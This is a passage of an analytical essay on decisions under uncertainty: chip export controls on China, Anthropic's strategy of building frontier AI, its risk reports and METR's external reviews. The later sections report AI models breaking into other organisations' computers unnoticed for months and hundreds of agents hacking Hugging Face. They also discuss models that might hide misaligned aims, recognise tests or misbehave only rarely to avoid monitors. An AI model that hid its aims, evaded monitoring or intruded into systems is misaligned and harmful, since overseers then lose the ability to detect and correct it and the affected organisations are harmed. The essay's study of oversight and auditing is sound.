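and its next warning deserves only a 25% chance. Someone who would take precautions at 10% should still act on it. Someone whose action threshold is 30% would have acted on the first warning but should now ignore the second, even if it happens to be the true one.

GPT-2 should not count as a full false alarm in this calculation. OpenAI said it was unsure, and its announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which Marcus and The Decoder both use. But people tend to remember the simplified version, so a cautious warning can damage its author's credibility nearly as much as a confident one.

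Direct evidence can make up for some of the lost trust. The programmer Simon Willison said in April that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement, but he expected the caution to be justified this time. Security researchers outside Anthropic had been reporting a sudden improvement in what AI could find, so he did not have to rely on the company's reputation. Officials and members of the public who cannot assess such reports depend much more on the company's record, so a false alarm damages their trust the most.

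Anthropic has since risked some of its credibility by publishing inconsistent figures. It did not update its ledger for about three months after 22 May, and by late July more than 150 findings had passed its own disclosure deadline. Schneier, who had praised Anthropic's restraint in April, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy" about the data. Anthropic's forecast about its competitors is easier to check. If few other companies have a model as good as Mythos Preview by June 2027, Anthropic will have been wrong about how little time defenders had.

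## American controls on AI chip exports to China

Since October 2022 the US government has tried to keep the chips used to train advanced AI models out of China, expecting that the country with more computing power would have better AI. Critics of the controls usually point out that Chinese companies have since built models only months behind the best American ones, while supporters point out that China still makes few advanced AI chips of its own. Neither fact shows what the controls achieved, because that depends on what China would have had without them.

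### The bet of October 2022

In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses American exports, announced that companies would need licences to send China the most powerful AI chips, parts for supercomputers, or equipment for making advanced chips. BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean newer processes). Americans could no longer help such factories without a licence.

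BIS gave mainly military reasons for the controls, saying that China used these chips for weapons, military planning and the surveillance of its own citizens. Three weeks earlier, the national security adviser had described a broader aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

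Success would look different under each aim. A few thousand smuggled chips could be very useful to an army but would hardly affect a national lead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that if advanced AI is a weapon, export controls are unlikely to stop an adversary from getting it, though they might still keep China from using AI throughout its economy.

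The policy rested on three forecasts. The first was that computing power would remain central to AI. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), officials had been following scaling laws, the observed tendency of AI models to improve with larger training runs. The second forecast was that China would be slow to make its own chips, since only a few countries produce the necessary tools. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and cost over $100 million each.

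The remaining forecast was that the government could enforce the rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says this assumed that officials could check who was using a chip after its sale, detect shipments through third countries, and stop Chinese companies from renting equivalent computing power online. The controls did not give officials any of these abilities.

Neither the announcement nor Sullivan's speech contains a probability, a date or a target for China's computing power, so nobody can score these forecasts precisely.

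### Predictions and results

Others made predictions that are easier to check. Within days of the announcement, ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, predicted that the controls would damage China's chip industry and disrupt its suppliers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that in late 2023 analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found fairly little smuggling but expected more.

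Many of the other forecasters wrote after seeing some results. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many past improvements in AI methods researchers could still have discovered under a limit on computing power, and found that such limits alone would probably not slow discovery dramatically. In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025), the engineering professor Kumar argued that the controls had only pushed China to build its own hardware. In January 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated how many chips a looser rule would let through. Most would be H200s, which are one generation behind Nvidia's best.

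The table measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each of which is the power of one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| ArentFox Schiff, October 2022 | Damage to Chinese chipmakers and disruption for foreign sellers | Both happened, though Huawei's AI chip sales later grew quickly |
| Center for a New American Security, late 2023 | Larger-scale smuggling | About 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 |
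| AI Frontiers, July 2025 | China unlikely to catch up in chipmaking for now | Huawei will make under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 |
| *Compute Requirements*, July 2025 | Controls unlikely to slow China's progress in AI methods | Fits events, but nobody has measured progress without controls |
| Kumar, December 2025 | China can succeed without Nvidia's advanced chips | Chinese companies still smuggle and rent them in large numbers |
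| Institute for Progress, January 2026 | New rule could allow up to a million chips | About 40,000 H200s had arrived by November |

In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that the Chinese company SMIC had made without EUV machines. The chip was well beyond the rule's 14-nanometre limit, so anyone who had expected the controls to hold SMIC at 14 nanometres was wrong. But making a phone chip is much easier than making AI chips in large numbers, so the release did not settle the argument about the controls, as it seemed to at the time. AI Frontiers cites testimony by the US commerce secretary that Huawei would produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. In 2024 China had legally imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips.

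In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with the best American ones. DeepSeek reported training the underlying model on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just within the 2022 limits. R1 was therefore better evidence that BIS had set the limits too high than that chips didn't matter, though many people concluded from it that the controls had failed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. After R1 came out, DeepSeek had to restrict access, presumably because it had too few chips to serve everyone.

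AI Frontiers mentions media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be sitting unused, which is some evidence against a severe shortage. It suggests that state-owned companies may have bought chips for political reasons and run them badly, but says there is only weak evidence that the controls encouraged this.

Smuggling was much larger than officials had planned for. Epoch AI estimated it in two ways, from chips that left legitimate supply chains and from chips on sale in China. Indictments and press reports point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 allows for undetected cases. Since investigators may have caught between 10% and 80% of the total, the plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

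Trade records also suggest smuggling but are hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found an even larger mismatch between Chinese and Taiwanese records. They acknowledge that part of it is innocent, because China records imports by where the goods were made, Taiwan records exports by where it ships them, and the figures include ordinary servers. They conclude from their own supply-chain data that China has received more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips.

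Chinese companies could also rent the chips abroad, usually legally. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a Singaporean company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Chinese customers. When Nvidia audited the company, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips, though it later said it had located substantially all of them. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

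### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity, and puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That would be roughly 14% of the approximately 20 million produced worldwide. A colleague got almost the same figure by estimating how much computing power China's AI companies needed. The two analysts did not share their numbers beforehand, but the second method involved so much guessing that their agreement is only mildly reassuring.

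China's chipmaking can look strong or weak depending on the measure. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, expects Chinese companies to ship 2.1 million AI chips in 2026, about 13% of the world market. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei's revenue from such chips was $7.5 billion in 2025. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. These figures are compatible because Chinese chips are weaker and Huawei makes only about half of them. The main limit on production is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output might stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

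### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

To judge the controls, we need to compare Chinese models with the ones China would have built without the controls. "China caught up" and "China is still behind" both compare Chinese models with American ones instead. China was also behind in 2022, so being behind now doesn't show that the controls worked. The 14% figure could mean that the controls worked, did nothing or backfired.

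| China's share without controls (invented) | Effect of the controls |
|---|---|
| 30% | Cut China's share by more than half |
| 14% | None |
| 10% | Raised it, by encouraging China to make chips |

AI Frontiers argues that without export controls, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019, bought many more, and probably become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. This seems plausible, but the Dutch government blocked that sale three years before the October 2022 rule, so most of the benefit came from the earlier decision. The 2022 rule should be credited only with what it added, such as restrictions on other tools and on the AI chips themselves.

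The Institute for Progress has published the clearest estimate of computing power with and without one part of the controls, though it covers only chips made in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of this new computing power as China. Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 chips would reduce the advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and how companies use the chips. The real controls could not achieve the larger advantage, because smuggling continues. Unrestricted H200 sales would still leave some controls in place, because Nvidia's best chips would remain banned.

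A rough calculation turns these advantages into time. Suppose both countries have equally good methods, and that effective compute, which combines computing power and efficiency, keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the later estimate that exposed the error in Bio Anchors. A country with one k-th of its rival's computing power would then be behind by

12 × log k / log 10.7 months.

| Policy | American advantage in new computing power | Chinese lag |
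|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21–49 times | 15–20 months |
| Unrestricted H200 sales | 1.2–6.7 times | 1–10 months |

On these assumptions, even perfect export controls would leave China less than two years behind. If the rest of the world has six times as much computing power as China, the formula gives a lag of about nine months. A Chinese model that appears several months after its American equivalent therefore doesn't prove that the controls failed. Such a lag would also be unsurprising if Nvidia had been free to sell H200s, so we can't infer the policy from the lag alone. The formula leaves out a lot, including how each country divides its chips among companies and how much Chinese developers learn from American models.

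Epoch AI notes that banned chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Without that markup, the money that bought 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would have bought 990,000 to 1.32 million. That alone would have raised China's total from 2.8 million to between 3.1 and 3.5 million. The true effect on purchases is probably larger, because some companies obeyed the law and bought no banned chips. But Huawei would also have sold fewer chips without the controls, which would have lowered the total.

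Economists can use a comparison group to estimate how the controls affect individual companies, but they have no comparable country to use for China as a whole. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares companies under American controls with companies that were not, before and after the controls began. Suppose annual growth fell from 10% to 4% at the controlled companies and from 10% to 8% at the others. The controls would then account for 4 of the 6 points, provided that growth in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If the other companies took customers from the controlled ones, the estimate would exaggerate the harm to China as a whole.

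### The choice in 2022

The best argument for the controls is that computing power had driven much of the recent progress in AI, and the United States and its allies controlled the tools for making AI chips. Japan and the Netherlands, the other main producers of those tools, adopted similar restrictions soon afterwards. The US government could also relax a control that proved unnecessary, but it could not recall chips once they had reached China. Even a partial reduction in China's access to computing power might matter a lot if AI became as important to military and economic power as officials feared.

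The case against the controls was also strong at the time. American companies were certain to lose sales, while the benefit was speculative. China would have more reason to buy from its own chipmakers, and those sales would fund their improvement. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* argues that officials cannot track chips at scale and that foreign companies replace American suppliers when American rules are stricter than those of allies. Sullivan had cited the sanctions on Russia, saying that Russia was using dishwasher chips in military equipment. That was weak evidence about China, which had a large electronics industry and far more money to replace imports.

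An example with invented numbers shows how much enforcement mattered. Suppose the controls cost the United States $50 billion. Each 10% cut in China's supply of computing power is worth $40 billion if computing power proves decisive and nothing if it doesn't. The table gives the action threshold for p, the probability that computing power is decisive.

| Cut in China's computing power | Benefit if computing power is decisive | Action threshold |
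|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200 billion | 25% |
| 25% | $100 billion | 50% |
| 10% | $40 billion | Never worthwhile |

An official who put p at 70% and expected a 50% cut would have made the right choice even if smuggling halved the effect. If smuggling and renting left a cut of only 10%, the official should have rejected the controls or first found a way to enforce them.

Three mistakes would therefore have changed the choice. Computing power might have stopped mattering, leaks might have undone nearly all of the controls' effect, or the controls might have sped up Chinese chipmaking so much that China ended up with more computing power than it would have had without them. None of these has clearly happened. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites an estimate that five large technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025,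 much of it for AI, so those companies, at least, still think computing power matters. The leaks were large, but nobody has shown that they undid nearly all of the effect. The third mistake is the hardest to rule out because the controls could take a decade to backfire.

The other errors affected only the size or timing of the policy. SMIC's 7-nanometre chip was a reason to restrict more equipment, the H800 was a reason to lower the performance limit, and the growth in smuggling was a reason to spend more on inspectors. An official who had foreseen all three in 2022 could still have chosen to restrict chips, but should have written a different rule.

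Some critics reject the aim of the controls rather than the forecasts behind them. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) argues that AI has no finish line and that countries gain power by using a technology widely, not by inventing it first. If so, a longer lead is worth little. But wide use also takes many chips, so the controls could still hold China back. AI Frontiers suggested that the controls might do more to limit how many people could use Chinese models than how good the models were.

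Restricting the chips was defensible given what officials knew, but doing so without a reliable way to track where the chips went was a mistake they could have recognised at the time. They also set no test for success and did not say what would change their minds. That makes it easier for both sides to claim that events have proved them right, and for the government to keep finding reasons to continue, as in the missile gap.

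### Decisions made after 2022

Each later change should be judged separately, on its own evidence. BIS made its first large revision in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the revision covered less powerful chips, more types of equipment and more countries. This was a sensible response, since Nvidia had designed chips to fit the old limits over the previous year.

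In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made to comply with the revised rules. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* had warned that Chinese companies were about to receive 1.3 million of them, which would more than double China's stock. The administration reversed the decision three months later. By then, smugglers had moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China, according to the *Financial Times*. Beijing then restricted imports of the H20. There may have been a good case for banning the H20 or for selling it, but the ban gave smugglers an incentive and ended too soon to have much effect.

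President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. Critics expected China to buy them in large numbers. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. But Brookings' *Ball game's over* reports that Chinese companies had received none by mid-May 2026 because Beijing objected. In November 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* reported that Nvidia had given up on these sales.

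The critics were wrong about how many chips would arrive, but this does not vindicate the approval, because the Chinese government prevented the harm they feared. An American official who approved the sales expecting China to buy a million chips took the same risk whether or not Beijing later refused them. Those who hoped that sales would keep China dependent on American technology did not get that outcome either.

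The US government took four years to address chip rentals, although it was already clear in 2022 that a company can use a chip without owning it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that officials began mapping these rentals after Kimi K3, a Chinese model, drew attention to them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule that took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send restricted chips to any data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H100s. They also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with significant computing power must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue.

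As of early December 2026, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Even if the new rule removed a quarter of China's computing power, the delay would be only about six weeks by the formula above. People comparing Chinese and American models could easily miss a delay that short. Counts of chips and rental contracts would show much sooner whether the rule is working.

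## Anthropic's choice to build the technology it warns about

Unlike the US government, which tried to slow down a rival in AI, Anthropic set out to influence its rivals by competing with them. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and it sold shares to the public in November 2026. In its prospectus, it warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

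Building something so dangerous can still be a good decision, as it arguably was for the physicists who started work on the atomic bomb. It depends on what would happen otherwise.

### The bet and its forecasts

Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" in a passage that the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quotes. The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers building the most capable models than to leave that to developers who care less about safety.

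Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a second reason. Some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers who stick to small ones could miss what matters most. Anthropic acknowledged in the same essay that research on large models might speed up a dangerous technology.

Anthropic's strategy relies on forecasts that other companies would build powerful AI without it, that it can make them more careful, and that it can tell when its own models become dangerous and can then stop. In 2023, Anthropic predicted that AI would keep improving quickly as developers used more computing power. That prediction has held up very well, but it doesn't show that the world needed another developer.

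Suppose a safety-focused company lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 6 percentage points if its rivals follow its example, and raises it by 2 points if they don't, because it makes the race more intense. With s as the probability that they follow, starting the company is worthwhile when

s × 6 > (1 − s) × 2, or s > 25%.

If the extra competition adds 6 points of risk instead of 2, the threshold rises to 50%. The numbers are made up, but they show how two people who are equally afraid of AI can disagree about whether Anthropic should exist.

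### Whether AI would have come anyway

If Anthropic closed tomorrow, other companies would almost certainly still build powerful AI. OpenAI and Google sell models of similar ability, and Chinese companies publish models only months behind. Anthropic's competitors plainly exist, whereas the Allied physicists were racing a German bomb project that was much less advanced than they feared.

It is harder to say whether AI would have come as soon without Anthropic. According to *Core views*, members of its founding team worked out scaling laws in 2019 and led the effort to train GPT-3, so they helped to start the race. Anthropic was careful at first not to speed it up. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began releasing it only when publicly available models had nearly caught up. The company is now so much larger that it probably affects how soon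 powerful AI arrives. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies, points to its deals for $500 billion of computing power and to the 26% of its AI development tasks that Claude now leads.

The forecast can also be self-fulfilling. If five companies would each stop if the others did, but each expects the others to continue, then all five continue and all five forecasts are correct. Anthropic's own leaders now seem to think an agreement is possible. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) links to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as an example of industry leaders wanting AI development to slow down soon. Amodei has also written that Anthropic and other safety advocates used to push for modest measures, such as transparency laws, because nothing more felt possible, and that Claude Mythos Preview helped make the risks undeniable.

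The forecast is strong as a claim that one company cannot prevent powerful AI by stopping its own development, but much weaker as a claim that the whole industry could not slow down.

### Influence on rivals

Amodei calls the second part of the strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the standard for everyone by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. There is some evidence of this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside AI companies, in which Google, Meta and OpenAI took part alongside Anthropic. Amodei also says that Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53, California's AI safety law, when supporting regulation was politically risky. A law influences rivals more reliably than an example does, because they have to obey it.

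However, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the industry was moving the other way by July. Companies that had once broadly prohibited military work were seeking it, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute named Anthropic as one of them. OpenAI has also stopped supporting export controls on chips, though Anthropic still favours them.

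Neither set of facts isolates Anthropic's influence. Without Anthropic, its rivals might still have accepted METR's assessment, and their pledges might have weakened even faster. A better test would be whether rivals copy a practice that Anthropic adopts first, at some disadvantage to itself, when no law or customer forces them to. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, and asked every frontier company to do the same. If no rival has done so within a year or two, that will be evidence against the race to the top.

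### Detecting danger and stopping

In 2023 Anthropic said it planned to promise publicly that it would develop models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards, and the promise became part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West summarises the policy as a pledge to stop building if the models' capabilities outstripped the company's ability to control them. Russell Alexander had asked what evidence would make the planners of the swine flu programme change course, and the pledge was an answer to that question for Anthropic's own plans.

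In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility, and the first forecast supports him. If rivals would carry on anyway, a company that pauses alone loses influence and prevents little. But that was just as true when Anthropic made the commitments, and it dropped them as its models were becoming more dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that by July the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

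The forecasts about influence and about stopping are also in tension. Amodei argues that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company attempting it is at the frontier. If so, stopping always reduces the company's influence, and it will always have a reason to delay. Anthropic could have retained a promise to pause provided its main rivals did too, which would have protected its position while still making public what evidence it considered serious enough to pause.

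Anthropic has shown that it can hold back for a while. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and Cotra notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some of their training after a series of incidents in 2026. The danger in those cases was visible, since anyone can check whether a model has broken into a computer. Misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is much harder to check for because a capable model might hide it.

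Even simpler problems have gone unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report for security specialists, points out that the system that screens for requests about chemical and biological weapons had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic did not notice at the time.

### The critics' statement and the company's reply

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' more specific charges that Anthropic presents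 self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, has abandoned its commitments to pause, and has lobbied to weaken safety bills.

Warning about a technology while building it is consistent if other people would build it anyway. A more damaging charge is that if researchers join Anthropic and investors fund it because they think it is the safe choice, its warnings bring people and money into the race that might otherwise have stayed out. The company would then be helping to fulfill its own forecast that the technology is inevitable. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, describes the danger as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

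The statement's signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares of MIRI, but also Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People who disagree this much about AI can't all have signed for the same reasons. Their agreement shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The statement also leaves out what OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies would do without Anthropic, which is the main thing one needs to know to judge Anthropic's bet.

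A company spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a fuller answer that Amodei had already given to similar criticism from Calvin in October. Amodei lists choices that cost the company money, such as strong safeguards against biological weapons, the delay of Mythos Preview and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. He accepts that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes, including a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. He regards the spending on computing power as ordinary business.

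Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, though he thinks circumstances forced several of them. The choices are decent evidence that Anthropic means what it says about safety. But a company can be sincere, as the officials who ordered the swine flu vaccinations were, and still be wrong about whether it would notice that its models had become dangerous.

### METR's review of the risk report

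Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the models it had by 15 July, and raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm. Anthropic also lists ways it could be mistaken. For example, models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and their behaviour may change suddenly as they get larger.

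Three members of METR reviewed this argument in October and tentatively agreed that the risk was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*), mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

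The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if this had been the only evidence, but accepted it because later tests showed that the model could not do research in key fields.

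### Why the reason for a low risk matters

A correct conclusion is enough for a single decision. If the risk in July was low, carrying on in July did little harm, even if the argument for it was wrong. But Anthropic makes the same decision again with each new model, so it needs reasons that will still hold for the next one.

Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to have dangerous aims, be able to act on them and get past the safeguards. The risk is roughly the product of the probabilities of these three conditions. The table uses made-up numbers to compare two explanations for the same low risk.

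| | Dangerous aims | Able to cause a catastrophe | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, safe because of good training | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Current model, safe because it is weak | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Next model, if the training was good | 1% | 80% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Next model, if only weakness made the last one safe | 20% | 80% | 50% | 8% |

Both explanations put the current model's risk at 0.1%, so checking whether the "low" rating was correct can't show which explanation is right. For the next model, their risk estimates differ by a factor of 20. METR mostly trusted the explanation that stops working as models improve, and Anthropic's strategy requires its models to keep improving. Anthropic is in a similar position to Ana, whose forecast led to the right choice only while the precaution was cheap.

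It is also getting harder to show that a model's abilities are weak. Anthropic's best tests of whether AI can automate research no longer help much, because the models now score near the maximum.

### How little quiet years prove

Anthropic's record might seem to settle the matter, since the company has been building powerful models for five years without a catastrophe. Suppose a careful strategy has a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a reckless one has a 10% chance, and that an observer starts out thinking Anthropic's strategy equally likely to be either. After five quiet years, the probability that it is careful is

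0.99⁵ / (0.99⁵ + 0.9⁵) = 0.951 / (0.951 + 0.590) = 62%.

A reckless company would get through those five years without a catastrophe 59% of the time. Each year without one multiplies the odds that the company's strategy is careful by only 1.1, so an observer who started at 50% would need 31 such years to be 95% sure. Even a careful company would have a 27% chance of causing a catastrophe over those 31 years. A catastrophe in the first year would raise the observer's probability that the strategy was reckless to 91%, but by then it would be too late to choose another.

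The calculation gives Anthropic too much credit because it assumes that the danger was the same every year. If METR is right that the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, the yearly chance of one might have been 0.01% under a careful strategy and 0.1% under a reckless one. Five years without a catastrophe would then raise the probability that Anthropic's strategy was careful from 50% to only 50.1%. Anthropic made a similar point in 2023, when it wrote that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until someone built very powerful AI.

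A period without incidents is better evidence about problems that would show up quickly. In a review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, METR (2026) said its confidence rested partly on the model's having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable for a model that misbehaves often, because somebody would probably notice, but those weeks would not reveal a model that misbehaves rarely or waits for a better opportunity.

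### What near misses and audits add

Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so people can learn from them sooner. Suppose a careful company has a 20% chance each year of a serious incident, such as a model breaking into someone else's computers, and a reckless company has an 80% chance. One year without an incident would raise the probability that a company is careful from 50% to 80%, and one year with an incident would lower it to 20%. Either result is stronger evidence than five years without a catastrophe.

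Anthropic has had such incidents. *The perilous state of frontier AI* describes three intrusions by its models. Nobody noticed them for months, not even the organisations whose systems the models entered. Anthropic found them only when it searched its stored logs, after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks luck is part of the reason Anthropic has had nothing as severe as the attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights other lapses from the August report, including one in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted.

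But companies can only report what they detect. If the reckless company in the example noticed an incident in only a quarter of the years that had one, it would report an incident in 20% of years, the same as a careful company that noticed everything. Outsiders could not then use the reports to tell which company was reckless.

Companies also have an interest in how people interpret incidents. According to Calvin, Anthropic told Congress that Claude's hacking was best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, with no sign of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that claim.

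An auditor can examine the models, the training and the monitoring without waiting for something to go wrong. Anthropic has recently made this easier. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

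Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Benton was leaving Anthropic's safety team for METR. These ties matter because an audit is less informative when the auditor is reluctant to fail a company. If an auditor passes 90% of careful companies and 30% of reckless ones, a pass raises the probability that a company is careful from 50% to 75%. If friendship leads the auditor to pass 70% of reckless companies, a pass raises that probability to only 56%, less than five quiet years would. METR's published reviews are somewhat reassuring, since METR criticised Anthropic harshly even when the company could have blocked publication.

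Secrecy is a more serious limit. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. That is a fair concern for a company worried about a race, but without the evidence, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, so even an honest auditor with full access may not know what to look for.

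Some parts of the problem are easier to measure. An auditor could stage 100 intrusions without warning the staff who monitor Anthropic's models, and count how many they catch. If the staff caught 25 and had recorded three real intrusions, the auditor could estimate that about twelve had occurred.
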